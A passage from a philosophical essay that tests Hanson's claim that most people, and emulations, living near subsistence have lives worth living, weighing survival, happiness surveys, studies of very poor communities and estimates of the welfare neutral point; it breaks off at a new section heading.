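Someone may want to keep living without thinking that her life has been good. In the online discussion between Hanson and Armstrong, a 56-year-old translator couldn't tell whether the good in life so far had outweighed the bad. If someone proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would ask, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" But the translator didn't want to die, and mentioned a husband, a cat, a coming holiday and the likelihood that dying is unpleasant. Only some of these are reasons to think the life is good.

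Being glad to have lived is different again. *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.3*, by Masahiro Morioka, Chastain and colleagues, includes an essay on what Morioka calls "birth affirmation", or saying yes to having been born. A mother might be glad she was born because her children exist, even if her life has been mostly painful. A person with a good life might wish, while depressed, that she had never been born. Hanson's 1994 test, whether the copy would think it better to have existed than not, measures this kind of gladness. The result is decent evidence about the copy's welfare, but it can make a bad life look good or a good life look bad.

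A life can be worth living and still be far from decent. Laura Purdy, whom Bayne quotes, thinks we should try to give every child "at least a normal opportunity for a good life" and avoid births that carry a significant risk of less than that. Bayne points out that, depending on what counts as normal, this may imply that a significant number of the world's children should not have been born. Purdy's standard is therefore much too strict as a test of whether a life is worth living, though it may be about right as a description of what we owe to people.

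Some of the disagreement over Hanson's scenario may come from this difference. He claims only that most emulations' lives would be above zero. Critics who are horrified by subsistence wages may mean that nobody should have to live like that, and they could still agree with him that most of these lives would be above zero.

### Staying alive as evidence

Very few poor people end their lives, so it is natural to infer that they find them worth living. The same inference would apply to emulations who were free to end their lives and did not.

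The fact that people go on living is some evidence that their lives are worth living, because they know more about their own lives than anyone else does, and someone whose life contained nothing but pain would have a reason to want it to end. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people with bad lives would end them. As an invented example, suppose that half of a population have lives worth living and half do not, and that over ten years 0.1 per cent of the first half and 2 per cent of the second half die by suicide. Survival would then be very weak evidence, since the share of people with lives worth living would rise only from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent among those still alive.

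We should expect the figure for bad lives to be low for many reasons. People fear death and the pain of dying. Benatar thinks evolution has given us a rosy view of our lives partly because it discourages suicide. People also have duties to others. Another participant in the translator's discussion mentioned knowing several people who didn't consider their own lives worth living but stayed alive to make the world better. Others hope for improvement. Such hope is often justified, and suicidal crises often pass, which is also why a suicide is poor evidence that the life as a whole was bad. But people may hope for years for an improvement that never comes.

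Religion and law can prevent suicide regardless of how people's lives go. A reader of Hanson's blog parodied him by proposing that anyone who does not want to commit suicide must value being alive. Another reader replied by imagining a society in which everyone believes that wanting to die leads to eternal torture in hell, and the authorities torture anyone who tries to die and fails. Nobody there would want to die, so by the proposed rule all their lives would be worth living, however badly their rulers abused and enslaved them. But their choice to live shows only that they prefer their lives to hell.

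Even a fully informed and fearless choice to go on living would be evidence only about the rest of a person's life. A man who had a terrible childhood may rightly expect his remaining years to be good, although his life as a whole will contain more bad than good. This problem is smaller for emulations. A new copy starts out as an adult who can consider her prospects, and her whole life is still ahead of her, unless one counts the past she remembers.

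Emulations might also have a better alternative than death. An emulation who could pause herself indefinitely would have zero welfare while paused, and she could arrange for someone to wake her if conditions improved. If she had this option, understood it and kept running, her choice would be much better evidence of a life worth living than a human's decision to stay alive. The fact that she kept running would be no evidence if her owner controlled the switch, and weak evidence if employers copied only workers who wanted to keep running whatever their lives were like.

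A different objection comes from neuroscience. Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan distinguishes wanting something, or feeling driven to get it, from liking it once one has it. In 1989 he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that drive them to seek rewards. The rats no longer ate on their own, but their faces still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when they tasted sugar. In a 2020 experiment, his group stimulated part of the amygdala when rats touched a rod that gave them electric shocks, and the rats came back to touch it again.

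Experimenters produced these unusual states in rats. In ordinary human life, people mostly want what they like, so a strong wish to live is still some evidence of enjoyment. But if wanting can occur without liking, an animal or a person could be strongly driven to keep living while enjoying very little of life. For a hedonist, the drive itself would add nothing to the life's value.

A desire theorist can reply that the wish to live doesn't have to be evidence of some other good. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, then someone who wants to live and does live is already getting something good. This helps Hanson's argument, but satisfying one desire doesn't guarantee that a person's welfare is positive overall. A prisoner who very much wants to live may also have unmet desires to be free, to see his family and to be out of pain.

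Parfit raises a further difficulty by imagining a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose every morning, and severe suffering if you don't take it. If every satisfied desire made life better, you would have a good reason to become addicted, which hardly anyone believes. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what a person wants for her life as a whole, so that her wish never to become an addict outweighs all the desires for a dose that she would satisfy as one.

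On that version, an emulation's wish to live counts in her favour if continuing to live is part of what she wants from her life. It counts for much less if the wish is only an unwanted urge to get through another shift. The people who stay alive out of fear of hell don't fit either description, because they want to live only as a way to stay out of hell.

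## What people in poor countries say about their lives

Staying alive is weak evidence that a life goes well, so Hanson relies mostly on what poor people say about their lives. Interviewers ask in three main ways, and a country can look like one of the happiest in the world or one of the less happy depending on which they use.

One way to measure well-being is to ask people for a life evaluation, an overall rating of their lives. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll, an annual survey covering most countries, ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10. The top step is the best possible life for them, and the bottom step is the worst. People then say which step they stand on now. In other surveys, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives on a similar scale.

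The World Values Survey asks people whether, taking all things together, they are very happy, quite happy, not very happy or not at all happy. A network of academics has run the survey in waves since 1981.

The remaining way is to ask about affect, or feelings as they occur. *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries* lists ten yes-or-no questions of this kind from the Gallup poll. Five cover good experiences the day before: feeling well rested, being treated with respect, smiling or laughing a lot, learning or doing something interesting, and feeling enjoyment. The other five cover physical pain, worry, sadness, stress and anger.

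A poor farmer would not be contradicting herself if she laughed with her children one evening, told an interviewer the next day that she was quite happy, and still put herself on step 3 because she knew how much better her life could be.

### Nigeria as the happiest country in the world

Nigeria ranked first in the survey that Hanson cites in *Lift Up Your Eyes*, followed by Mexico, Venezuela, El Salvador and Puerto Rico. He doesn't name the survey, but a report on the Indian news site Rediff lists the same top five and attributes the ranking to the 1999–2001 wave of the World Values Survey, published in New Scientist. The United States came 15th and Japan 20th.

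In the 2000 wave of the World Values Survey, 1,351 of the 2,022 Nigerians surveyed, or about two thirds, called themselves very happy, according to *World Values Survey 2000, Wave 4* (2021) in IHSN's catalogue of survey data. The catalogue also has Nigerian answers for 1990 (*Feeling of happiness (V18)*), 1995 (*World Values Survey 1995, Wave 3*, 2021) and 2012 (*Feeling of happiness (V10)*, 2021). The World Database of Happiness has the answers for 2018 in *Study European/World Values Survey (2021)*.

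| Year | People who answered | Very happy | Quite happy | Not very happy | Not at all happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 993 | 39.8% | 26.2% | 26.1% | 8.0% |
| 1995 | 1,987 | 46.4% | 38.1% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 2,022 | 66.8% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| 2012 | 1,759 | 54.9% | 28.9% | 12.1% | 4.2% |
| 2018 | 1,237 | 46.5% | 25.9% | 18.5% | 8.7% |

The ranking dates from when reported happiness in Nigeria was at its peak. Between 2000 and 2018, the share of Nigerians who said they were unhappy rose from about 8 to 27 per cent. *Distributional Findings on Happiness*, from the World Database of Happiness, converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, on which Nigeria's average fell from 8.29 to 6.99.

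The early samples were also better off than the country as a whole, which makes them a poor guide to life near subsistence. In *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World*, Deaton (2008) explains that the World Values Survey, especially in its earlier rounds, mostly interviewed literate people in cities in countries such as Nigeria, India, China and Ghana, because the organisers wanted people comparable with those in richer countries. Deaton thinks these people were almost certainly more satisfied than the typical inhabitant.

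Nigeria also does less well when researchers combine the happiness question with one about satisfaction. ScienceBlogs' *Subjective well-being in 97 countries* (2012) gives the two questions equal weight and ranks Denmark first and Nigeria 29th, four places below Finland. Its data seem to come from the 2005–2007 wave, for which Scientific American's *Who's happy?* also reports Denmark first, with Zimbabwe last. Some of Nigeria's fall may be due to people's answers changing between waves.

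Nigeria scores far below Finland on the ladder. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter that contains the rankings, averages the Gallup answers from 2023 to 2025. Finland ranks first of 147 countries with 7.764, and Nigeria ranks 106th with 4.788. Mexico ranks 12th with 6.972, but it is a middle-income country and few Mexicans live near subsistence.

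Hanson's other finding, that the happy outnumber the unhappy even in poor nations, is better supported than the ranking. In Nigeria, the happy outnumbered the unhappy in every wave in the table, by about two to one even in 1990.

### Ladder scores and national income

Rich and poor countries differ most in their answers to the ladder question. Deaton used the first Gallup World Poll, from 2006, which asked the same questions in 132 countries. No earlier poll had national samples from so many poor countries. The samples represented everyone aged 15 or over, except in Angola, Cuba and Myanmar, where Gallup interviewed only city dwellers. Average scores were 7.5 to 8.5 in North America, western Europe, Japan, Australasia and Saudi Arabia. The lowest averages, from 3.1 to 4.5, were in sub-Saharan Africa, Cambodia and Haiti, the country whose joy Hanson hoped a documentary would convey.

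For the 123 countries with income figures, Deaton fitted a line of this form:

S = c + 0.838 · ln(y)

Here S is a country's average ladder score, y is its GDP per person after adjusting for local prices, ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant. Doubling y adds 0.838 × ln 2, or about 0.6 of a step, whatever a country's starting income. A country with 32,000 dollars per person is five doublings richer than one with 1,000 dollars, so its predicted score is about 2.9 steps higher. An extra thousand dollars goes with a much bigger difference in score in a poor country than in a rich one, because it is a larger share of income there.

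Deaton found no support for earlier researchers' suggestion that extra income stops mattering once a country has met its people's basic needs. When he split the countries at 12,000 dollars per person, the slope was steeper among the richer ones (1.625 against 0.690), though the figure for rich countries is imprecise. In *A Reassessment of the Relationship between GDP and Life Satisfaction*, Proto and Rustichini (2013) found instead that satisfaction rises clearly with income up to about 15,000 dollars per person and then flattens. They did not assume any particular shape for the relationship, and they controlled for lasting differences between countries. The two studies disagree about rich countries, but in both, higher income goes with higher satisfaction in the poor countries that concern Hanson's argument.

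Deaton suggests that people in poor countries rate their lives so low because they judge them by a global standard, rather than mostly comparing themselves with their neighbours. People in Togo know from television and newspapers how well Danes live, and Danes know how hard life is in Togo, so both put the top and bottom of the ladder in roughly the same place. If he is right, a low score may partly reflect what a person knows about richer countries, and peasants before mass media might have rated their lives higher in the same material conditions.

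The wording of the question also seems to matter. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) compared the ladder with the satisfaction question in the latest wave of the World Values Survey. In the same countries, satisfaction averaged one point higher than the ladder score. Earlier comparisons had found gaps of 0.3 to 0.6 points, with larger gaps where incomes were low. The satisfaction scores were not significantly correlated with national income. Galbraith and colleagues suggest that the image of a ladder makes people think more about income. That seems likely, but the World Values Survey covered only 40 per cent of the countries in the Gallup poll, so some of the difference in how the two measures relate to income may come from which countries took part.

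### The lowest scores today

In the 2026 rankings, 46 of the 147 countries average below 5, the middle of the ladder, and 13 average below 4. Most are poor. Afghanistan is last with 1.446, and the next lowest are Sierra Leone (3.251), Malawi (3.284), Zimbabwe (3.346) and Botswana (3.464). Ethiopia has 3.985 and India 4.536. The list leaves out Haiti, Burundi and South Sudan, which are among the world's hardest places to live.

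Poverty doesn't fully explain the ranking. Mozambique is one of the poorest countries in the world but averages 5.336, well above Botswana, which is several times richer. Lebanon, long a middle-income country, scores 3.723 after years of economic collapse and war. Afghanistan's score is extremely low even for a very poor country. Its average has dropped by nearly 2.7 points since 2013, according to KabulNow's *Afghanistan Again Ranked World's Least Happy Country in 2026 Global Happiness Report* (2026). This drop suggests that war and loss of freedom, as well as low income, lower scores.

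A country's average score can give only a minimum for the share of its people who are near the bottom. Suppose a share s of a country's people score from 0 to 3. Everyone else scores at least 4, so the average must be at least 4 × (1 − s). Since Afghanistan's average is 1.446, at most 36 per cent of Afghans can be on step 4 or higher, and at least 64 per cent must be on step 3 or lower. The same calculation gives at least 19 per cent for Sierra Leone and 18 per cent for Malawi. The true shares are probably much larger, because these minimums would be exact only if every low scorer chose 0 and nobody chose a step above 4. For countries that average above 4, such as India and Nigeria, the calculation gives no minimum.

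### Yesterday's feelings

Ladder scores are not direct evidence of how people feel, which is what matters to a hedonist. Gallup's question about whether people smiled or laughed a lot the day before is the closest match to the title of Hanson's earlier post, "Poor Folks Do Smile".

Helliwell and colleagues measure positive emotions by averaging answers about laughter, enjoyment and learning something interesting, and negative emotions by averaging answers about worry, sadness and anger. Worldwide, positive emotions are about twice as common as negative ones. Both kinds vary less between countries than ladder scores do. This fits Hanson's picture fairly well, since a country can have a low ladder score without its people being miserable most days.

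However, the two-to-one ratio does not show that good feelings outweigh bad ones by two to one, even for the world as a whole. The averages count yes answers regardless of how strong the feeling was, so sadness over a disappointment counts the same as sadness over the death of a child. The negative average also leaves out physical pain and stress, although Gallup asks about both, and these may be particularly important in the lives of people who do heavy work and can't afford a doctor.

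In Afghanistan, people's feelings are as bad as their ladder scores. KabulNow reports that Afghans had the lowest level of positive emotions of any country and one of the highest levels of negative emotions. Even without the ladder scores, these results suggest that a poor person's typical day there goes badly.

### Meaning and purpose

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* used Gallup data from 132 nations and found that people in poor nations reported more meaning in their lives than people in rich ones, although their life satisfaction was much lower. Interviewers had asked people whether they felt that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The sample was from 2007 and had more than 140,000 people, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*.

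According to a 2014 article on the blog Philosophy of Science Portal, 95 to 100 per cent of people in Sierra Leone, Togo, Kyrgyzstan, Chad and Ethiopia said that their lives had meaning, compared with about two-thirds in Japan, France and Spain. Four of those five poor countries now average below 4.5 on the ladder.

Oishi and Diener found that religion explained part of the difference, even after they allowed for education, fertility and individualism. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research review, reports a correlation of −0.33 between nations' average sense of meaning and their average life satisfaction. Within a nation, though, people who find more meaning in their lives tend to be more satisfied. One explanation in the review is that people in miserable conditions turn to religion to cope, which eases their misery without making their lives satisfying.

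More recent data come from the Global Flourishing Study, whose first wave covered 202,898 people in 22 countries. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* describes a question asking people to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they agree that they understand their purpose in life. The study also combines answers about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships into a flourishing score. In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. Indonesia is much poorer than Japan but not near subsistence, so the result mainly shows that a country can score well without being rich.

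A sense of meaning may contribute a lot to welfare on a desire or objective list theory, but less on a hedonist one. Someone might find great meaning in working to keep her children alive while wishing she didn't have to. The near-unanimous answers from Sierra Leone are therefore good evidence that its people don't consider their lives pointless, but weaker evidence that their lives are pleasant.

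### Interviews with very poor people

National samples include shopkeepers, officials and landowners as well as the poor. A few researchers have instead sought out people with very little money and asked them about their lives.

For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001), Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, worked in the sex trade or slept on the street. On a scale from 1 to 3, their average satisfaction with life as a whole was 1.93, just below the neutral point of 2, but their average ratings of particular parts of life were positive. The researchers concluded that these people were less satisfied than better-off groups but more satisfied than one might expect, perhaps because of strong family ties and friendships. The sample was small, and the positive ratings for parts of life are hard to reconcile with the slightly negative rating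 for life as a whole.

*The Economic Lives of the Poor* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2007) uses household surveys from 13 countries to describe people living on about a dollar a day. In Udaipur, a poor rural district of India, adults in 37 per cent of the extremely poor households had gone a whole day without food at some point in the past year. Yet poor people there did not report particularly low happiness. They did report a lot of stress, and about 12 per cent had been so worried or tense for a month or more that it interfered with sleeping, eating or working. A survey that asked only about happiness or only about anxiety would therefore give an incomplete account of their lives.

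Galbraith and colleagues collected the largest set of interviews. Local researchers asked 2,966 people at 19 sites in 18 countries the satisfaction question, in the local language and on a scale from 0 to 10. Most were farmers, fishers, herders and foragers who live largely off the land or sea, and only 64 per cent of households had received any cash during the study period. The average score was 6.8. Four sites, in Brazil, Chile, Paraguay and Guatemala, averaged above 8, as high as the richest countries.

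The headline average is less reassuring about the poorest people in the sample. To estimate wealth, the researchers added up the market value of possessions such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes. At six sites these came to less than 50 dollars per person:

| Site | Possessions per person (dollars) | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | 4 | 5.1 |
| Vavatenina, Madagascar | 24 | 5.3 |
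| Illizi, Algeria | 24 | 6.9 |
| Bassari Country, Senegal | 27 | 5.2 |
| Kumbungu, Ghana | 40 | 5.5 |
| Turkana, Kenya | 43 | 5.8 |

The mean of these six averages is 5.6, compared with 7.3 for the other 13 sites. Wealth may not be the reason. Five of the six sites are in sub-Saharan Africa, so the gap could reflect other differences between regions, and the Mongolian herders of China's Ordos Desert averaged only 5.3 despite having more possessions than people at any other site. In the study, the village a person lived in explained much more of the variation in satisfaction than household wealth did. Still, the communities that scored above 8 had far more possessions than the farmers of Chiredzi, so their scores shouldn't be taken as typical of people with almost nothing.

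The study has other limits. Its researchers interviewed only heads of households, who have more say over their lives than their dependants do, and left out villages in unusual circumstances, such as those receiving a lot of aid. At some sites, interviewers let people who were unused to rating things with numbers point to a place on a line instead, which made no significant difference to the average. Interviewers asked about household finances and the problems of climate change before they asked about satisfaction, which would more likely have lowered the scores than raised them.

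Smaller studies mostly find that people without much money can be fairly satisfied. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* describes earlier research that found high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, and the highest among the most traditional Maasai. *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, found scores only slightly above neutral. Many of the satisfied people in those societies gave no detailed reason. This is not a reason to doubt them, since many people in rich countries would also struggle to explain why they are fairly happy.

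### How close these people are to subsistence

In June 2025 the World Bank set its line for extreme poverty at 3 dollars a day, based on the poverty lines that low-income countries use. Someone at the line can buy in a day about what 3 dollars would have bought in the United States in 2021. The bank estimated that about 800 million people, roughly one in ten worldwide, lived below the line.

Hanson's "billion humans" at subsistence is therefore about right if extreme poverty counts as subsistence, though strictly it often doesn't. Banerjee and Duflo calculated that the typical poor household in Udaipur could spend up to 30 per cent more on food if it gave up alcohol, tobacco and festivals. These families often went hungry but still kept some money for a wedding or a religious holiday. They lived just above the minimum, much like Hanson's emulations with their small comforts.

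The people in Galbraith and colleagues' study may be further from bare subsistence than their low cash incomes suggest, because they grow, catch or gather much of what they use. An earlier study of 33 similar communities in the tropics, which Galbraith and colleagues cite for comparison, found an average cash income of 593 dollars a year per adult, or about 1.60 dollars a day. Counting crops, livestock and forest products raised the average to 2,174 dollars, or almost 6 dollars a day. So a community may have almost no money and still live at about twice the World Bank's poverty line. High satisfaction in such communities is good evidence that people can do well without much cash, but weaker evidence about people who barely have enough to eat.

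Countries where most people live below the extreme poverty line may provide more useful evidence about extreme poverty itself. Among these countries, Malawi has a ladder average of 3.284 and the Democratic Republic of Congo has 3.761, both among the lowest in the world. Mozambique's average is 5.336, which is above the middle of the scale.

### Taking the answers at face value

If people mean what they say, most poor adults are happy. Every survey wave in Nigeria supports this, though the early samples over-represented city dwellers, and so do the reports from Udaipur. There are serious exceptions. Calcutta's street dwellers and sex workers were not satisfied on average, and Afghans score very low on both feelings and life evaluation. Even where most people are happy, a large minority may not be. In 2018, more than a quarter of Nigerians called themselves unhappy.

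The ladder answers are darker than the others but do not contradict them. A person who chooses step 4 places her life closer to the worst she can imagine than to the best, without saying that it is bad for her. If a life becomes worth living at step 2, most people in nearly every poor country outside Afghanistan may have such a life, but if it does so only at step 5, most people in many of the poorest countries may not. The answers also depend on how people use the scale and how far they have got used to being poor. At face value, Hanson can claim that most poor people call themselves happy, which supports his argument, but he needs to say at which step a life becomes worth living before he can claim that the ladder supports it too.

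## Where on the scale a life stops being worth living

To tell whether a life on step 4 of the ladder is good or bad for the person living it, we need to know the neutral point, the score that corresponds to zero welfare. Similarly, 4 degrees is above freezing in Celsius but far below it in Fahrenheit, so we can't tell from the number alone whether it is below freezing.

Many comparisons don't need a neutral point. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute, a charity raises 100 people from 6 to 8 on the scale for a year, and they gain 200 points in total wherever the neutral point is. If the charity instead gives each of them an extra year of life at 6, they gain 600 points if the neutral point is 0 but only 100 if it is 5. Hanson's argument also depends on the neutral point, because it is about whether it is good for poor people and emulations to exist at all.

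Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, a summary they wrote for the institute, give a formula for the value of extra years of life. Without its terms for grief and for uncertainty about the future, it is:

W = (S₁ − N) + (S₂ − N) + … + (Sₙ − N)

Here S₁ is the person's score in the first year, Sₙ is her score in the last year, and N is the neutral point. If the sum covers every year of her life, W is her life's total welfare. This assumes that the score captures everything that matters to her welfare and that each step on the scale stands for the same amount of welfare.

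Suppose someone will live another 30 years at 7 on the scale. Those years are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points if the neutral point is 5, and 150 points if it is 2. Dupret and Plant point out that lowering the neutral point makes the same life two and a half times as valuable without changing any fact about it.

If someone will live 30 years at 4, those years are worth −30 with a neutral point of 5 and +60 with a neutral point of 2. The choice between 2 and 5 can therefore determine whether a typical person in a very poor country has a life worth living, though it hardly matters for a typical Finn.

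### Eight estimates

One way to find the neutral point is to ask people where it is. Dupret and Plant collected eight estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82 when converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Two come from the institute's 2023 pilot survey and one from a 2019 survey in Ghana and Kenya. The other five come from unpublished work by Peasgood and colleagues, by Moss at the think tank Rethink Priorities, and by Jamison and colleagues.

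| Study | What people had to judge | Sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana and Kenya survey | The point on the ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Institute's pilot | The level of satisfaction at which life stops being worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
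| Moss | The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |
| Institute's pilot | The level at which they would be as satisfied as dissatisfied | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Moss | The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The average of 2.82 is a poor summary of these results because it mostly reflects how many researchers asked each kind of question. Six of the questions are about death, non-existence or whether life is worth living, and their answers average about 1.9. Answers to the other two are above 5. Dupret and Plant also give an average weighted by sample size, 2.58, but almost nine tenths of the weight comes from Jamison and colleagues.

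The scales differ as well. Moss's runs from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure and happiness, and Jamison and colleagues also mix several ideas of well-being in one scale, so an answer of 2.5 on either may not correspond to 2.5 on the ladder. Peasgood and colleagues used a method from health economics, asking people to choose between a longer life in a worse state and a shorter life in a better one, rather than asking about a well-being scale. Yet theirs is the figure the British Treasury's guidance cites. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on it, partly because nobody outside the project can read the study.

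### Why questions about death get low answers

In the institute's pilot, 79 people answered two questions about the same satisfaction scale, and their answers to the two questions were about four points apart. When the researchers asked where they would put themselves if they were just as satisfied as dissatisfied, almost everyone gave a similar answer, and about 70 per cent of the full sample of 128 chose exactly 5. When the researchers asked at what level life would stop being worth living for them, leaving aside any effects on other people, 48 per cent answered 0 and another 22 per cent answered 1.

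These people apparently think that someone can be very dissatisfied with her life and still have a life worth living. Perhaps they don't equate welfare with satisfaction. A woman who has failed at everything she set out to do might rate her life at 2 but still enjoy her meals and her friends, and she might reasonably think these make it worth going on.

Other explanations make the low answers less trustworthy. People may think about their families when they imagine being dead, even if the question tells them not to. They may picture a temporary bad period, although the researchers meant a permanent state. Some may feel it is wrong to call any human life not worth living unless it is utterly miserable. Fear of dying and other reasons for staying alive despite a bad life could also lower the answers. People may also be judging only whether their lives would be worth continuing.

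Questions about balance avoid most of these problems, but people may choose 5 simply because it is the middle of the scale and looks like the right answer. The institute's researchers say they can't rule this out. Moss's question about the lowest acceptable level also invites a high answer, because a person can think a year at 5 unacceptable, in the sense that nobody should have to put up with it, and still think it better than no year at all.

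The questions are also hard to answer. In an earlier trial with 24 people, the institute got so many nonsensical answers that it shortened and simplified the survey. The later answers look more sensible, but the researchers remain unsure whether 1.26 is a valid estimate of the neutral point. The low answers are probably best read as a lower limit for the neutral point, because nearly all the likely errors make people too reluctant to say that death would be better.

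### The only estimate from very poor people

The lowest estimate, 0.56, is also the only one from people living near subsistence. It comes from a 2019 survey of more than 1,800 low-income people in four regions of Ghana and Kenya, described in IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*. IDinsight, a research organisation, carried out the survey for GiveWell, which evaluates charities. According to *Lessons from applying value of statistical life and alternate methods*, the people surveyed consumed on average only 329 dollars' worth of goods per head. Seventy people answered the question about where on the ladder life becomes worse than dying.

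Their answers matter because the whole sample rated their lives so low. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) gives an average ladder score of 2.8, well below what the researchers had expected. If the neutral point is 0.56, the average respondent is more than two steps above it.

The profiles also include long interviews, in which some people described what step 0 meant to them. James, a farmer in Ghana, put himself on step 2. He thought step 0 was worse than death, and described it as having no wife, children or friends and having to do all the weeding alone. Hamisi, a labourer in Kenya whose family had gone to bed hungry four times in the past month, put himself on step 1. He also thought step 0 was worse than death, but for him it meant having no food, no work and a house without walls.

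Tabitha, who had liver disease and often could not afford her medicine, put herself on step 0. She rejected the question of which step marks the point where a life becomes worse than death, saying that such a life could be on step 9 or 10, like that of a woman whose rich husband cheats on her. She understood the ladder to be about material things and thought that what makes a life worse than death is emotional. If she is right, the ladder has no neutral point. Many others seem to have understood the ladder similarly, because people describing its steps mostly talked about money and possessions and mentioned health far less often.

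An average of 0.56 from 70 people in two countries is too little evidence to set the neutral point for the world's poor and so conclude that nearly all of them have lives worth living. The question was also about dying, and some people who heard it thought it made no sense. But the average is fair evidence that poor people who rate their lives at 2 or 3 mostly don't mean they would be better off dead, even if a reader in a rich country might assume they do.

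### Zero, five or something between

Researchers who need a neutral point have often just picked one. Richard Layard and colleagues, for example, used 0 in 2020. This is convenient because it never implies that extending someone's life would be bad for her. But nobody can score below 0, so it also implies that no life can be bad, not even one of constant agony. That is very hard to believe, and it would make Hanson's claim about poor people true by definition, since everyone's life would be at or above the neutral point.

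The case for 5 is more principled. If welfare consists of being satisfied with one's life, then someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied should have zero welfare, and most people in the pilot put that state at 5. The usual objection is that a great many people score below 5, so a neutral point of 5 implies that keeping them alive is bad for them. Dupret and Plant think this arguably makes 5 too high.

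This objection to Hanson's critics comes close to begging the question. The two sides disagree about whether a great many poor people have lives below zero, so one can't choose the neutral point by assuming that they don't. The objection is stronger if it appeals to what these people say about themselves. Most of them want to go on living, and in many poor countries most also call themselves happy. It would be strange to tell them they are wrong about this because they put themselves low on a ladder scale.

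The case for 5 is also weaker for the ladder than for a satisfaction scale. Halfway between "extremely dissatisfied" and "extremely satisfied" is a natural place for indifference, but the ladder's midpoint depends on the best and worst lives a person can imagine. It might be a very bad life if the worst is years of torture and the best is modestly pleasant, or a good one if the worst is merely dull and the best is bliss. Almost all the low scores from poor countries come from the ladder, so the more principled argument for 5 does not straightforwardly apply to them.

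A threshold such as 2 avoids the worst implications of both 0 and 5. However, it is hard to justify choosing 2 over 1 or 3, except that people in surveys give answers close to 2.

Dupret and Plant suggest that the point at which a life stops being worth living may depend on what welfare is. For a hedonist, a life is good if it is happy on balance. If 5 on a happiness scale means being neither happy nor unhappy, then the neutral point is 5, whatever anyone thinks. If welfare is instead a person's own judgement of her life, people already decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, so perhaps they can also decide at what level of satisfaction life stops being worth living. Surveys of people's opinions are then the right method, and the answer may vary from person to person.

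People may put the neutral point for satisfaction near 2 because they believe that someone at that level would, on average, feel neither happy nor unhappy. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking people with low satisfaction scores how they feel during the day. If it is right, a hedonist and a life-satisfaction theorist could use different neutral points on their scales and still mostly agree about whose lives are good.

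### Asking people directly

Researchers can also skip the scale and ask people whether their lives contain more happiness or more suffering. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, reports several such surveys in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In one, 40 per cent of Americans said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 16 per cent said more suffering, and 44 per cent said about the same of each. Nine per cent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results.

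The 44 per cent who reported an even balance make these figures hard to interpret. If an even balance means zero welfare, 16 per cent of Americans are below zero. But many people seem to think that a good life needs more than an even balance. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who on average thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* cites another result from the same study, that people thought a single life needs considerably more happiness than suffering to be worthwhile, even when the two are equally intense. By that standard, most of the 44 per cent would also fall below zero, and a majority of Americans would have lives not worth living.

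That conclusion seems too bleak, given that only 9 per cent wished they had never been born. People may judge an imaginary life more strictly than their own. Knutsson raises a different doubt, arguing that happiness and suffering are probably not measurable enough to add up and compare. If so, a person who says that her life contains more happiness than suffering may only be saying that it is good overall. Her answer would then be less useful as a measurement of feelings, but it could still be useful for learning what people think of their own lives.

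The results are also hard to reconcile with ladder scores, which average about 4.5 in India and just under 7 in the United States. If scores in each country follow a bell curve with a plausible standard deviation of 2, the cutoff for the lowest 16 per cent is about 2.5 in India and nearly 5 in the United States. So if about 16 per cent of people in both countries have more suffering than happiness, and these are the people with the lowest ladder scores, no single neutral point fits both countries. Either Indians and Americans use the ladder differently, or the ladder is a poor measure of the balance of happiness and suffering.

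MacAskill also reports a study in which Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues contacted people at random times and asked whether they would skip what they were doing if they could. Skipping a shift at work, for example, would mean sleepwalking through it and waking up at home. The researchers compared the parts of life that people would skip with the parts they would keep, and found that about 12 per cent of people would in effect rather skip all of it.

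Asking whether someone would want to skip an experience is a clever way for a hedonist to locate zero. It compares the experience with having none at all, and it avoids most of the fear and duty that complicate questions about death. A wish to skip is a fairly good but imperfect sign that a moment is unpleasant. A person may want to skip a mildly pleasant train journey because she is impatient to see her friends, and she may refuse to skip a miserable afternoon with her sick father because she thinks she ought to be there.

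MacAskill tentatively concludes from this evidence that about 10 per cent of the world's people have lives below the neutral point. The direct surveys probably included very few people living near subsistence, so they provide little evidence about whether that share is much higher among the very poor.

### What people would give up to live longer

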